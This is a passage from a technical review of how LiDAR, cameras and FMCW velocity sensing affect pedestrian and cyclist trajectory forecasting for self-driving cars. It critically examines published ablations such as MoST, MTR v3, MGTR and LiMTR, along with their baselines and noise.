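$P$ is zero where no pedestrian has been detected nearby. The last part of the network therefore combines this map with features taken directly from the LiDAR and the street map, so it can raise the probability where the detector discarded someone. These features also influence the individual forecasts, so the predicted path of a detected pedestrian can bend around an undetected one.

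Luo and colleagues tested the network on recordings from several North American cities, using average precision calculated over grid cells instead of paths. For forecasts seven seconds ahead, the network scored 19.3, compared with 16.6 for the best of five earlier forecasters. It scored 16.8 without the scene-level part, so that part accounted for nearly all of the advantage. Its probabilities were also better calibrated, off by 1.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.7 for the next best model.

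Forecasts for individual pedestrians hardly improved. The most likely position after 7 seconds was off by about 1.7 meters, the same as for several earlier models. These scores cover only pedestrians that the detector found, and the researchers set every detector to find 70 percent of them. The experiment supports keeping information that boxes discard, but it had no camera-only version and so can't show how much of the benefit depends on LiDAR. (Waymo researchers later simulated missed detections when testing MoST, a forecaster that receives sensor features as well as tracks.)

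*Li-ViP3D++* (Halinkovic, Masarykova et al., 2026) compares systems with and without LiDAR on the nuScenes dataset. Its network contains a set of queries, vectors that each represent one possible road user. The network collects camera and LiDAR features around each query's estimated position, and a learned gate sets the weight given to each sensor. The network then updates the query, compares it with the query's recent history, and outputs a box and six possible paths over the next 6 seconds.

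The main score, end-to-end prediction accuracy (EPA), rewards the network for road users that it both detects and forecasts well, and penalizes invented ones. ViP3D, the camera-only system, and Li-ViP3D, an earlier version with LiDAR, use the same kind of queries:

| | ViP3D, cameras only | Li-ViP3D, with LiDAR | Li-ViP3D++, with LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, pedestrians | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.413 |
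| EPA, bicycles | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.187 |
| EPA, cars | 0.277 | 0.295 | 0.532 |
| Detection mAP, pedestrians | 0.311 | 0.305 | 0.433 |
| Detection mAP, bicycles | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.325 |
| Detection mAP, cars | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.717 |

The first attempt to add LiDAR lowered EPA for pedestrians and bicycles. The second attempt nearly doubled the camera-only EPA for pedestrians and more than doubled it for bicycles, although bicycle detection barely improved.

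How a network combines the sensors therefore matters at least as much as whether it has LiDAR. ViP3D made 9,132 predictions that were 2 to 4 meters from a real road user, Li-ViP3D made 8,676, and Li-ViP3D++ made 1,349. Li-ViP3D and Li-ViP3D++ both use LiDAR, so better distance measurement alone doesn't explain the drop. The published results include no version of Li-ViP3D++ with its LiDAR switched off, so they don't separate the sensor's contribution from that of the new design.

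The gate's weights are only weak evidence on this point. LiDAR received an average weight of 45.7 percent, which Halinkovic and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies on both sensors. But the weight rose only from 44 percent for road users with fewer than five laser points to 48.5 percent for those with more than 100. It should vary more than that if the gate closely tracked the quality of the LiDAR data.

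Reducing the camera images from 1,600 by 900 pixels to 900 by 544 lowered overall EPA by 37 percent for ViP3D, 28 percent for Li-ViP3D and 6 percent for Li-ViP3D++. LiDAR seems to make the forecasts less dependent on high-resolution images, at least when the network uses it well.

### LiDAR that measures velocity

The LiDARs behind most public datasets measure only distance, so software has to work out speed from several sweeps. A frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) LiDAR measures speed directly. It emits a continuous beam, and an object moving toward or away from the sensor shifts the frequency of the returning light. For a wavelength $\lambda$ and a frequency shift $f_D$, the speed along the beam is

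$$v_r = \frac{\lambda f_D}{2} = v\cos\theta$$

where $v$ is the object's speed relative to the sensor and $\theta$ the angle between its motion and the beam. Software then subtracts the car's own motion.

The cosine is a serious limitation for predicting who will cross. The sensor measures nearly all of the woman's 1.25 meters per second when she walks along the sidewalk toward the car, but only 0.12 meters per second when she starts walking straight across the road from a point 30 meters ahead of the car and 3 meters to the side.

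In *4DLidarOpen*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) released recordings made in Beijing with one FMCW LiDAR and four conventional ones. Several members of the team work for Hesai, which makes LiDARs. When the team gave a detector each point's velocity, its average precision rose from 17.6 to 48.3 for pedestrians, from 41.0 to 60.5 for cyclists and from 22.6 to 34.0 for cars. A moving person stands out from a wall or parked car more clearly in velocity than in shape. The size of the gain is less certain, because the same sensor scores 76.8 for pedestrians in the paper's main comparison. The velocity test apparently used a weaker setup or different scoring.

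Velocity also improved short forecasts. Three networks predicted how far the contents of each grid cell would move in one second. Adding velocity cut the average error by 7 to 12 percent for cells moving at 0.2 to 5 meters per second, a range that covers pedestrians and most cyclists but also slow cars. The error fell by similar amounts across the beam and along it, even though the sensor measures speed only along the beam. Dense points can partly make up for missing velocity. With the best network, a conventional LiDAR with dense points but no velocity had an error of 0.64 meters, compared with 0.62 meters for the FMCW LiDAR with velocity.

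Over 3 seconds, forecasts using data from the FMCW LiDAR had a minADE of 1.47 meters, compared with 1.58 and 1.98 for two conventional LiDARs. These results combine all classes of moving road user. The three sensors also differ in density and field of view, so the FMCW sensor's velocity measurements may not explain the whole gap.

In a staged scene where a pedestrian darted out, the system with velocity data detected the person one frame (a tenth of a second) earlier than the system without it. In another, it detected a crossing electric bicycle 4 frames earlier and reached a stable detection after 4 frames instead of 29.

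### The case for cameras alone

Cameras are cheaper than LiDARs, record far more detail on a person, and can pick up colors, brake lights and traffic signals. *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) reports a camera system that reached 92.1 percent of the detection performance of LiDAR-based systems. The paper estimates hardware costs of $2,000 to $5,000 for the camera system, compared with $15,000 to $85,000 for LiDAR and cameras together. This evidence is modest because the performance gap could be larger for pedestrians or cyclists than it is overall, and the paper reports weaker results at night, in poor weather and at a distance.

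According to the same paper, the system has a range of 50 to 60 meters, which may be enough in a city. A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour that reacts within a second and brakes at 5 meters per second squared needs about 33 meters to stop. At 90 kilometers per hour, it needs about 88 meters.

LiDAR's main advantage is in measuring distance. One way to estimate a person's distance $r$ with a single camera is from their height in the image. If their true height is $h$ and the camera's focal length is $f$ pixels, an error of $\delta p$ pixels in the image changes the distance by about

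$$\delta r = \frac{r^2}{f\,h}\,\delta p$$

In the Waymo images described earlier, a 2-pixel error in measuring the height of a person 1.7 meters tall shifts the estimated distance by half a meter at 30 meters and by 2 meters at 60. Real systems reduce this error with other cues, such as where the feet touch the ground.

The same 2 pixels correspond to only 3 centimeters of sideways distance at 30 meters. In good light, a camera can therefore measure quite well how fast someone is crossing in front of the car, while an FMCW LiDAR barely measures that speed directly. The camera's poor distance measurements matter more for a cyclist riding toward the car or a pedestrian walking along the road.

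At night the camera loses much of this advantage. *TriLICT* (2026) compares networks that mark which pixels in an image belong to people. Each score is the overlap between the marked and labeled areas as a percentage of the total area they cover. At night, the best camera-only network scored 49.0 percent, while the TriLICT network, which combines a camera with LiDAR, scored 74.3 percent. CLFT-Base, an older network that also uses both sensors, scored 70.4 percent, so the benefit of combining them doesn't depend on one design. The test measured how well the networks outline people in an image, and LiDAR might help even more with locating people in space.

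Rain interferes with LiDAR more than darkness does. In examples from *RESOLVE* (2026), a dataset recorded by roadside sensors, LiDAR detection was generally steadier than camera detection at night, but raindrops weakened the laser echoes and shortened the range. Even a high-resolution LiDAR missed some nearby objects.

LiDAR alone is also far from perfect at detecting people. Abdel Madjid and colleagues cite top scores of 56 percent for pedestrians and 93 percent for vehicles on KITTI, an older benchmark, and recommend adding cameras for this reason. Detection scores don't measure how much harm a missing sensor causes on the road. Crashes of camera-only vehicles are more direct evidence of that.

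At long range, cameras and LiDAR can each help with the other's weakness. *CLOCs-R* (2026) cites an earlier system, CLOCs, that added a camera detector to a LiDAR detector and improved car detection most at 40 to 50 meters, where laser points are sparse. But CLOCs only rescored objects that the LiDAR detector had already proposed, so it could not recover anyone the LiDAR detector had missed completely, even if the camera image was clear.

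## Experiments that give the forecaster a point cloud of the whole scene

The most direct way to find out what a point cloud adds to a forecast is to train the same forecaster with and without it. Several teams have done this on Waymo's motion dataset since the LiDAR data came out in 2023. Both versions get the same LiDAR-measured tracks of bounding boxes, so the comparison measures only the effect of the information that the boxes leave out.

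The boxes leave out most of the street as well as posture. Oerlemans and colleagues list the static features on Waymo's map: lanes, road lines, road edges, crosswalks, driveways, speed bumps and stop signs. If a hedge runs along the sidewalk where the woman is walking, a forecaster with only the boxes and this map has no information about it.

Waymo's five LiDARs send out about 239,000 pulses per sweep, or 2.6 million over the 11 sweeps in a forecasting window. That is far too many for a transformer to process as individual tokens, so each design first condenses the points into ten to several hundred tokens. How it does this largely determines whether the tokens retain any information about posture.

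### Objects from a detector

Chen and colleagues published the first of these experiments together with the LiDAR data. They started with SWFormer, a detector already trained to find objects in Waymo's separate perception dataset, and froze it so that training the forecaster wouldn't change it. SWFormer normally discards objects with a confidence below 0.5, but they lowered the threshold to 0.1 to keep more of the doubtful ones.

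Each remaining object, up to 140 per sweep, was represented by 135 numbers: the 128 from which SWFormer computes its output, the box's center and size, and the probability that the object belongs to the foreground. A small attention network condensed the objects from all sweeps into ten tokens of 256 numbers each, which Wayformer received along with its usual input.

The description of the scene was therefore reduced from up to 208,000 numbers to 2,560. Some of the original 128 numbers may well describe a person's outline, but ten tokens for a whole street have little capacity for details such as the angle of one pedestrian's shoulders.

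These are the results 8 seconds ahead, without and with LiDAR:

| | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 0.35 → 0.37 | 0.29 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.37 |
| Miss rate | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.18 → 0.17 |
| minADE | 0.54 → 0.54 m | 1.08 → 1.06 m | 1.10 → 1.09 m |

The closest path barely improved for any class. The clearest gain was in mAP for pedestrians and vehicles, so LiDAR seems to have helped Wayformer mainly to rank its paths. Because the scores are rounded, a rise from 0.35 to 0.37 could be anything from 0.01 to 0.03, and a drop in miss rate from 0.11 to 0.10 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02.

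For cyclists, mAP fell even though the other two scores improved. Chen and colleagues suspect noisy laser points. The detector, SWFormer, is another possible cause, because they give its training settings only for vehicles and pedestrians. If it was not trained to detect cyclists, its features would describe them poorly even with clean points.

Chen and colleagues also tried variations of the design. These scores are averages over the three classes and over 3, 5 and 8 seconds:

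| Version | mAP | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Main version, threshold 0.1 | 0.4191 | 0.5553 m |
| Threshold 0.5 | 0.4087 | 0.5675 m |
| No threshold | 0.4005 | 0.5692 m |
| Without foreground probability | 0.4110 | 0.5601 m |
| Without box sizes | 0.4008 | 0.5773 m |
| Without box coordinates | 0.3947 | 0.5852 m |

Removing the coordinates worsened the forecasts most. Without them, the tokens describe objects but not their locations. This suggests that Wayformer used the tokens largely to locate things, although it would also need locations to match a posture feature to the right person.

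Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised mAP by 0.010, so some of the low-confidence objects were useful. Few of them can be people missing from the tracks, because the tracks come from the offline labeling system. Some may be posts or bushes that SWFormer misclassified as people, which would still be useful to a forecaster as obstacles.

In the example images, the forecasts with LiDAR no longer run into parked cars. It's odd that avoiding them should require LiDAR, since parked cars normally have boxes too. One possible reason is that Wayformer takes in only a limited number of nearby road users, so it may leave out some parked cars.

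### Labeled blocks of space

A detector finds only the kinds of object it was trained to find. *MGTR* (Gan, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) instead takes its LiDAR features from a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every part of the scene, including vegetation and buildings. The forecaster, developed at the self-driving truck company TuSimple, reached first place on Waymo's leaderboard.

The segmentation network divides the space around the car into small 3D blocks called voxels and computes features and a class label for each. MGTR adds each voxel's position, pools neighboring voxels into larger blocks, and turns each larger block into a token. For each road user, it then selects the tokens closest to the road user's current position and to where the road user would be if they kept their current velocity.

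In the ablation, LiDAR changed mAP as follows:

| | Without LiDAR | With LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.3730 | 0.3820 |
| Cyclists | 0.2900 | 0.2997 |
| Vehicles | 0.3895 | 0.3896 |

Forecasts improved by about 0.01 each for pedestrians and cyclists, but not for vehicles. This would fit if the benefit came from surroundings that the map lacks, because the map's lanes already narrow down where most cars can go.

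Gan and colleagues also show examples in which MTR forecasts that pedestrians will walk through bushes or buildings, while MGTR forecasts that they will go around. LiDAR is the likely reason, because the obstacles are in the point cloud and not on the map. But the models differ in other ways too. MGTR's main idea is to process the tracks and the map at several levels of detail, because different kinds of road user need different levels, so the examples don't isolate LiDAR's effect as cleanly as the ablation does.

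The ablation used only a fifth of the training data, so it could overstate or understate the benefit of LiDAR. A forecaster trained on fewer tracks learns less about where people tend to walk, so LiDAR may provide information that the forecaster would have learned from more data. But a network also needs many examples to learn to use a new input, especially for cyclists, who are rare in the data.

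In *MTR v3*, Shi, Shi and Jiang (2024) used a similar design with the full training set and won Waymo's 2024 challenge. They say they added LiDAR to capture vegetation and buildings, which HD maps often lack and which they consider crucial for predicting how pedestrians move. The LiDAR tokens come only from the current sweep, and each covers a block 1.6 meters square and 6 meters tall. The model uses the 192 nearest tokens for each road user.

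A block that size averages the woman together with the pavement around her and anyone walking close beside her, so her posture is almost certainly lost. Information about her surroundings is much more likely to be preserved. If the 192 blocks all sit on different patches of ground, they cover about 490 square meters, which is more than the 394 that someone walking at 1.4 meters per second can reach in 8 seconds. They cover only about 2 percent of the area that a car moving at 10 meters per second can reach in the same time. That difference alone could make LiDAR more useful for pedestrians than for cars in this design.

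The next table compares MTR v3 with MTR++, the LiDAR-free forecaster it extends, on the validation set:

| | MTR++ mAP | MTR v3 mAP | MTR++ minADE | MTR v3 minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 0.489 | 0.517 | 0.349 m | 0.335 m |
| Cyclists | 0.356 | 0.379 | 0.711 m | 0.714 m |
| Vehicles | 0.470 | 0.482 | 0.750 m | 0.688 m |

mAP improved the most for pedestrians, and minADE improved the most for vehicles. Shi, Shi and Jiang added LiDAR, but they also let the intention points that seed the candidate paths move during decoding, specifically to reduce distance errors. It's plausible that the moving points helped vehicles and LiDAR helped pedestrians, but the published results include no version with only one of the two changes.

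MTR v3, which used LiDAR, reached a soft mAP of 0.497 on the challenge leaderboard, compared with 0.474 for ModeSeq, which did not. Both entries combined several trained models. The gap seems to come mostly from pedestrians, for whom MTR v3 had an mAP of 0.52 on the validation set and ModeSeq had 0.47 on the test set. For vehicles, both had 0.51. But MTR++ had already reached 0.49 for pedestrians with a single model and no LiDAR, so more than a third of the pedestrian gap can be closed without LiDAR.

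### Tokens for everything without a box

The experiment that most directly separates people from their surroundings is by Mu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *MoST*. The team, from Waymo, sorted each sweep into three kinds of scene element:

- **Ground**, cut into tiles of 10 by 10 meters.
- **Road users**, meaning the points inside each bounding box.
- **Open-set objects**, meaning every other cluster of connected points. A wall or a hedge belongs here, and so does a person whom the detector missed.

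The camera data enters through the laser points. A pretrained image network called SAM turns each camera image into a grid of features, and MoST projects every laser point into the image to look up the features at that spot. For scene element $i$ in sweep $t$, it then computes the vector

$$F_{i,t} = \text{pool}(u_{i,t}) + \text{pool}\big(g(P_{i,t})\big) + h(b_{i,t}) + \tau_t$$

where $u_{i,t}$ are the image features of the element's points, $P_{i,t}$ the points themselves, $b_{i,t}$ the box around them and $\tau_t$ a learned marker for the time. The functions $g$ and $h$ are small networks, and pooling merges a varying number of points into one vector. Attention then relates the elements to one another and across time. Averaging over the sweeps leaves one token per element, up to 768 in total, which go into Wayformer.

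Mu and colleagues report that MoST improved soft mAP by 6.6 percent and minADE by 10.3 percent, but those figures come from different versions. The version with 64 candidate paths improved soft mAP by 6.6 percent and minADE by 5.9 percent, while the version with six candidates improved soft mAP by 2.4 percent and minADE by 10.3 percent.

To find out which tokens mattered, the team removed one kind at a time from a version that used only the current sweep:

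| Version | Soft mAP | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, no sensor data | 0.4110 | 0.5830 m |
| All three kinds of token | 0.4321 | 0.5483 m |
| Without road-user tokens | 0.4273 | 0.5520 m |
| Without ground tokens | 0.4241 | 0.5514 m |
| Without open-set tokens | 0.4112 | 0.5654 m |

Without the open-set tokens, soft mAP fell to the level Wayformer achieves without sensor data, and about half of the improvement in minADE disappeared. Removing the road-user tokens hurt the forecasts much less. Any improvement from LiDAR or the cameras revealing posture would have to come through those road-user tokens. Mu and colleagues suggest that a box is usually enough to describe how a road user is moving, and that a scene contains only a handful of road users.

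The open-set tokens could have helped either by revealing undetected people or by showing surroundings such as hedges and walls, and the scores don't separate the two effects. The surroundings seem the likelier explanation on this dataset, since the offline tracks leave few people undetected.

This is still weak evidence against posture helping the forecast, because the scores are averaged over all classes, including vehicles, which have no posture. If the whole loss from removing road-user tokens fell on pedestrians and cyclists, each of those two classes would lose 0.007 instead of 0.005. The supplement to *MoST* (2024) has no class-by-class results either.

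MoST also discards most of the detail on a person. The full version keeps 65,536 laser points for the whole scene across all 11 sweeps. If these were spread evenly over 768 elements, each element would have about 85 points, or about eight per sweep. A person 30 meters away returns 73 points in a single sweep. SAM's grid has 64 columns per image. If the images are 1,920 pixels wide, a person at 30 meters fills roughly one column and four rows of that grid, and pooling then averages those cells together.

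Using all 11 sweeps instead of one raised soft mAP from 0.4321 to 0.4380 and left minADE unchanged. The gain could come from capturing movement, such as a swinging leg, or from filling in parts of the scene that a single sweep misses.

### Cameras in place of LiDAR

If the surroundings account for most of the gain, a camera should be able to supply much of it too. Mu and colleagues tested this by removing either the image features or the LiDAR features from the single-sweep version:

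| Added to the boxes and map | mAP | Soft mAP | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3995 | 0.4110 | 0.5830 m |
| LiDAR | 0.4040 | 0.4212 | 0.5486 m |
| Camera | 0.4118 | 0.4265 | 0.5483 m |
| Both | 0.4162 | 0.4321 | 0.5483 m |

Camera and LiDAR produced nearly the same minADE, and using both did not improve it further. The camera scored slightly higher than LiDAR on soft mAP, and adding LiDAR to the camera raised the score by another 0.0056.

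The camera-only version probably still depended on LiDAR, because MoST uses laser points to divide the scene into elements and to assign image features to them. Another variant ignores the point cloud and instead uses a grid of 256 image tokens from each of the eight cameras. It reached a soft mAP of 0.4261 and a minADE of 0.5495 meters, almost identical to the camera-only version in the table. Grouping by LiDAR therefore hardly affected accuracy, though it reduced the number of tokens from 2,048 to at most 768.

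These very different inputs all bring minADE to within about a millimeter of 0.549 meters, which is suspicious. They may all contain the same useful information about the surroundings, or part of the improvement may come from the extra tokens and the network layers that process them, whatever the tokens contain. A control with meaningless tokens of the same size would distinguish these explanations, but the published ablations don't include one.

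These results don't show that the car could do without LiDAR, which still supplied the tracks. The scores also aren't split by lighting, so they don't show how much worse the camera performs at night.

### Missing boxes and missing maps

Sensor tokens might be most valuable when the boxes or the map are wrong. In MoST's design, someone without a box can still appear as an open-set object. Mu and colleagues simulated missed detections by deleting a random share of the road users in each scene, and simulated a bad map by deleting road segments:

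| Share deleted | Soft mAP, road users deleted | Soft mAP, map deleted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4396 | 0.4396 |
| 10% | 0.4302 | 0.4217 |
| 30% | 0.4235 | 0.4010 |
| 50% | 0.4164 | 0.3499 |

MoST still matched Wayformer when half the road users' boxes were missing, but this doesn't show that the sensor tokens made up for the missing boxes. The paper gives Wayformer's soft mAP in this comparison as 0.4121, close to the 0.4110 it scored with every box in place. The 0.4121 is therefore probably also a score with complete boxes, in which case the paper doesn't report how much Wayformer loses when boxes are missing. If Wayformer was also missing half the boxes, losing them didn't lower its score, and the sensor tokens had nothing to make up for.

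The simulation also measures only what happens when a person's neighbors are missing, because the forecaster needs a track for the person whose path it predicts. It can't test the more dangerous case, in which the person about to step into the road has no track.

Deleting the map did far more harm. With 30 percent of the map missing, MoST's soft mAP was 0.010 lower than Wayformer's, and its minADE was 0.602 meters compared with 0.583, so Mu and colleagues are slightly generous in describing it as on par with forecasters that have a perfect map. Sensor tokens can add things that the map leaves out, but they were a poor substitute for the lanes. In one example, a vehicle entered a plaza with no map coverage, and MoST predicted that it might follow an arrow painted on the ground, a possibility Wayformer missed. LiDAR range alone would hardly reveal a painted arrow, so that improvement came from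 the camera.

Mu and colleagues also collected 4,024 scenes on which MoST or Wayformer had done particularly badly. On these, MoST raised soft mAP from Wayformer's 0.238 to 0.268, or 12.4 percent. They present this as a more pronounced improvement in difficult situations, but the absolute gain of 0.030 is about the same as the 0.027 across all scenes. The percentage is larger because Wayformer scored lower on the difficult scenes. In one example, MoST's predictions for a cyclist included a path across the street.

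### How much of the gain could be noise

None of these experiments reports repeated training runs. Training the same network from different random starting values gives slightly different scores, and without repeats it's hard to tell how much they differ.

Mu and colleagues list what appears to be the same version of MoST twice, with soft mAPs of 0.4380 and 0.4396 and minADEs of 0.5487 and 0.5515 meters. These differences give some idea of how much the scores vary by chance, and might arise only because MoST forms its final paths from random samples of its predicted distribution. The minADE difference of 0.0003 meters between camera and LiDAR is therefore too small to be meaningful, while the soft mAP gain of 0.021 from using both is probably real.

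Chen and colleagues' results are less steady. Adding a second layer to the network that condenses the detected objects lowered average mAP from 0.4191 to 0.3998. That drop is about twice the average gain from LiDAR in their 8-second results, where mAP rose by 0.02 for both pedestrians and vehicles and fell by 0.01 for cyclists. They also chose the threshold, the number of LiDAR tokens and the number of layers using the same validation set on which they reported the gain. This favors the LiDAR version unless Wayformer was tuned as much.

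Cyclist scores are probably the noisiest. When Shi, Shi and Jiang combined several variants of MTR v3, mAP rose by 0.050 for cyclists, 0.032 for vehicles and 0.003 for pedestrians. A large gain from combining models suggests that the individual models disagree. Waymo's mAP averages scores for eight path shapes, so a change of 0.08 in average precision for one rare shape, such as a U-turn, moves the class's score by 0.01. That is as much as LiDAR changed the cyclist score in either the Wayformer or the MGTR experiment.

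The pedestrian result is more convincing than the cyclist result because it is consistent. Pedestrian mAP rose by about 0.02 in Wayformer, by 0.009 in MGTR and by 0.028 in MTR v3, where LiDAR was one of two changes. Cyclist mAP fell by 0.01 in Wayformer and rose in the other two.

Even where LiDAR improves forecasts, the gain is small enough that other changes can match it. Mu and colleagues also trained Wayformer without sensor data but with three decoders, whose forecasts they combined. This version had a minADE of 0.549 meters and a soft mAP of 0.424, about the same as a single decoder with LiDAR. Adding camera tokens to it lowered minADE by only another 2 percent but raised soft mAP by 4 percent.

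### Newer work

Few researchers have followed up these experiments with new class-by-class comparisons. One reason is that the most widely used benchmarks still provide mainly tracks and maps, as *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* notes. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 version of ModeSeq still builds on an encoder for tracks and maps alone.

Other recent work feeds sensor data into systems that plan the car's own path. *Let LiDAR Decide Where to Look* (2026) describes a planner that uses LiDAR to choose which parts of a scene to process, keeping about a quarter of the tokens. On nuScenes, its planned path was an average of 0.52 meters from the reference path. When the researchers removed the 3D positions attached to the tokens, the error rose to 0.96 meters and the collision rate rose from 0.04 to 0.43 percent. Removing the other components they tested had much smaller effects. Chen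 and colleagues saw a similar effect when they removed box coordinates from their model.

The same system also predicts how the selected parts of the scene will move. When LiDAR was used to select the tokens, the system's error over 2 seconds was 55.5 percent lower than if it had assumed that every moving object stayed still. The reduction was 42.4 percent when attention in an image network selected the tokens, and 42.9 percent when they were selected at random. But the objects selected with LiDAR moved an average of 12.9 meters in that time. Most of them must have been vehicles, since a pedestrian would have covered less than 3 meters.

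## Experiments that give the forecaster one person's points or skeleton

A single token that covers a whole block of street can hold little detail about one pedestrian's posture. A more direct test of whether posture or gaze improves forecasts is to give the forecaster only the laser points on the person whose path it predicts, or a skeleton estimated from those points. If either helps, the improvement should be easiest to find in these experiments.

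### LiMTR and the points inside one box

Oerlemans and colleagues built LiMTR to recover the posture and gaze cues that, as Chen and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier, a box hides. They kept MTR as it was and added an encoder for the laser points on the target, meaning the road user whose path the model is predicting. The encoder works in four steps:

1. In each of the 11 sweeps, it keeps the points inside the target's box, enlarged by 15 percent in case the box is slightly off. It takes at most 512 points, chosen at random if there are more, and fills any empty slots with zeros.
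2. It moves and rotates the points so that the target is at the origin and faces forward. Each point also carries its intensity and the target's class.
3. It runs every point through the same small network $g$ and keeps the largest value of each feature across the points. This design, called PointNet, gives the same result in whatever order the points arrive.
4. A second network $h$ condenses the 11 results into one vector of 256 numbers.

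With $p_{i,t}$ as point $i$ in sweep $t$, the vector is

$$F = h\Big(\max_i g(p_{i,1}),\ \ldots,\ \max_i g(p_{i,11})\Big)$$

LiMTR passes this vector to the attention layers and also straight to the layers that output the paths.

According to the point-count formula for Waymo's older roof LiDAR, a pedestrian fills all 512 slots only within about 11 meters of the sensor. A car seen from the side, 4.5 meters long and 1.5 meters tall, fills them at distances up to about 32 meters. The encoder therefore receives many more points for vehicles.

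Oerlemans and colleagues retrained MTR without LiDAR as their baseline. The table shows both models' scores on Waymo's validation set, averaged over 3, 5 and 8 seconds. The last column has the scores that Shi and colleagues published for the original MTR on the same set.

| | MTR, retrained | LiMTR | Improvement | MTR, as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minADE, pedestrians | 0.3693 m | 0.3613 m | 2.2% | 0.3456 m |
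| minADE, cyclists | 0.7896 m | 0.7565 m | 4.2% | 0.7016 m |
| minADE, vehicles | 0.8845 m | 0.7990 m | 9.7% | 0.7665 m |
| Miss rate, pedestrians | 0.0855 | 0.0810 | 5.3% | 0.0741 |
| Miss rate, cyclists | 0.2097 | 0.2041 | 2.7% | 0.1830 |
| Miss rate, vehicles | 0.1756 | 0.1686 | 4.0% | 0.1527 |
| mAP, pedestrians | 0.4292 | 0.4363 | 1.7% | 0.4364 |
| mAP, cyclists | 0.3630 | 0.3702 | 2.0% | 0.3594 |
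| mAP, vehicles | 0.4165 | 0.4214 | 1.2% | 0.4534 |

Every score improved, and average minADE fell by 6.2 percent. About two thirds of that drop came from vehicles.

### Does LiMTR use posture or gaze?

Oerlemans and colleagues note that mAP rose most for pedestrians and cyclists, and suggest that the model may be inferring gaze or pose from the points. Shi, Shi and Jiang added LiDAR to MTR v3 to capture buildings and vegetation, but these can't explain the gain here, because LiMTR uses only the points inside a box drawn around each person, and almost none of those points can come from either.

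Gaze is very unlikely to be the reason, because the laser points are too sparse to show it. They are also too sparse to show head direction except at close range, so the trunk and limbs are the remaining explanation.

The scores give little support for those either. mAP is the only measure on which pedestrians and cyclists both gained more than vehicles. Miss rate improved most for pedestrians in percentage terms but least for cyclists, and minADE improved most for vehicles, which have no posture. Laser points on a vehicle might show the angle of its front wheels, or whether it is a bus or a hatchback, which Waymo's labels don't distinguish. These details could help a forecast, and the same encoder could be extracting similarly basic information about people, such as whether someone labeled a pedestrian is on a scooter.

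The differences in mAP between the classes are also tiny. It rose by 0.0049 for vehicles, 0.0071 for pedestrians and 0.0072 for cyclists. The main results appear to come from one training run per model, but in smaller experiments on a tenth of the data, Oerlemans and colleagues trained each version twice and reported the spread. The typical standard deviation was about 0.003 for average mAP and 0.010 meters for average minADE. The difference between two single runs varies by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or roughly 0.004 and 0.014 meters. Compared with that, LiMTR's gain of 0.042 meters in minADE looks real, while its gain of 0.006 in average mAP could be luck. The gap of 0.002 between pedestrians and vehicles means nothing by itself. (Runs on the full dataset probably vary less, but scores for a single class vary more than the average of three.)

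One of the smaller experiments bears directly on body movement. If LiMTR were picking up a swinging leg or a turning trunk, it should do better with 11 sweeps than with one. These are the results, with the standard deviation of the two runs in brackets:

| Sweeps | mAP | minADE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 (0.0005) | 0.9428 m (0.0097) |
| 3 | 0.3311 (0.0019) | 0.9376 m (0.0135) |
| 6 | 0.3333 (0.0031) | 0.9337 m (0.0110) |
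| 11 | 0.3388 (0.0003) | 0.9507 m (0.0166) |

Eleven sweeps gave the best mAP and the worst minADE, and Oerlemans and colleagues conclude that the runs vary too much to show which number of sweeps is best. A single sweep can show a wide stride or which way the torso faces, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the usefulness of body movement for forecasting than against that of posture.

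The encoder may also discard posture, because it keeps only the largest value of each feature over the whole body and does not record which body part that value came from. Han, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Human Motion Prediction with LiDAR Point Clouds*, object to this use of PointNet because it overlooks the body's structure. When they also pooled the features separately for each body part, their errors in forecasting people's joints 0.4 seconds ahead fell by 4.5 percent.

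Some of LiMTR's gain may come from the added layers rather than from the points. When Oerlemans and colleagues varied the depth of the encoder's three blocks from 2 to 14 layers, larger versions tended to have lower minADE. The deeper networks may have extracted more from the points, or MTR may have benefited from more parameters and an extra route to the output layers. They didn't test a version with the same layers and meaningless points, which would distinguish these explanations. Oerlemans and colleagues also think that intensity contributes meaningfully, but they didn't test the points' coordinates alone, so their experiment shows only that intensity did better on minADE than range or elongation.

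When a model shares weights between classes, its predictions for one class can improve even if that class's input hasn't changed. *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes a version of MTR in which the vehicle intention points adapt to the scene while pedestrians keep the original fixed ones. Pedestrian mAP still rose by 7 percent with one variant and 10 percent with another. LiMTR's gain of 1.7 percent is small by comparison, so it can't be attributed to pedestrian posture without more evidence.

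### The weak baseline

The original MTR, which uses no LiDAR, beats LiMTR on seven of the nine scores in the table above, nearly ties on pedestrian mAP, and loses only on cyclist mAP. On average, its minADE is 0.6046 meters and its mAP is 0.4164, compared with 0.6389 meters and 0.4093 for LiMTR. The retrained baseline is further behind, at 0.6812 meters and 0.4029.

Oerlemans and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible cause is that they used their own training schedule (60 epochs, 192 scenes per batch). The two sets of scores may also come from slightly different versions of the dataset, since Waymo says LiDAR arrived with version 1.2.0, after MTR's scores came out in 2022. The version difference seems less likely to matter. *ControlMTR* (2024), which reports entries in the 2023 and 2024 challenges, lists 0.6114 and 0.4218 for plain MTR in its ablation. If those are minADE and mAP,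 as they appear to be, someone else got close to the published scores when the newer data was already out.

Too little training isn't a good explanation either. *Motion Transformer (MTR)*, the code page by Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2022), lists scores for MTR trained on 20 percent of the data. Its minADE was 0.6697 meters, better than that of the baseline retrained on all the data, but its mAP was only 0.3437. Whatever went wrong in the retraining hurt distances far more than confidences. A change in how the model reduces its 64 paths to six could have that effect, since spreading the six paths out tends to worsen minADE, but the paper doesn't mention such a change.

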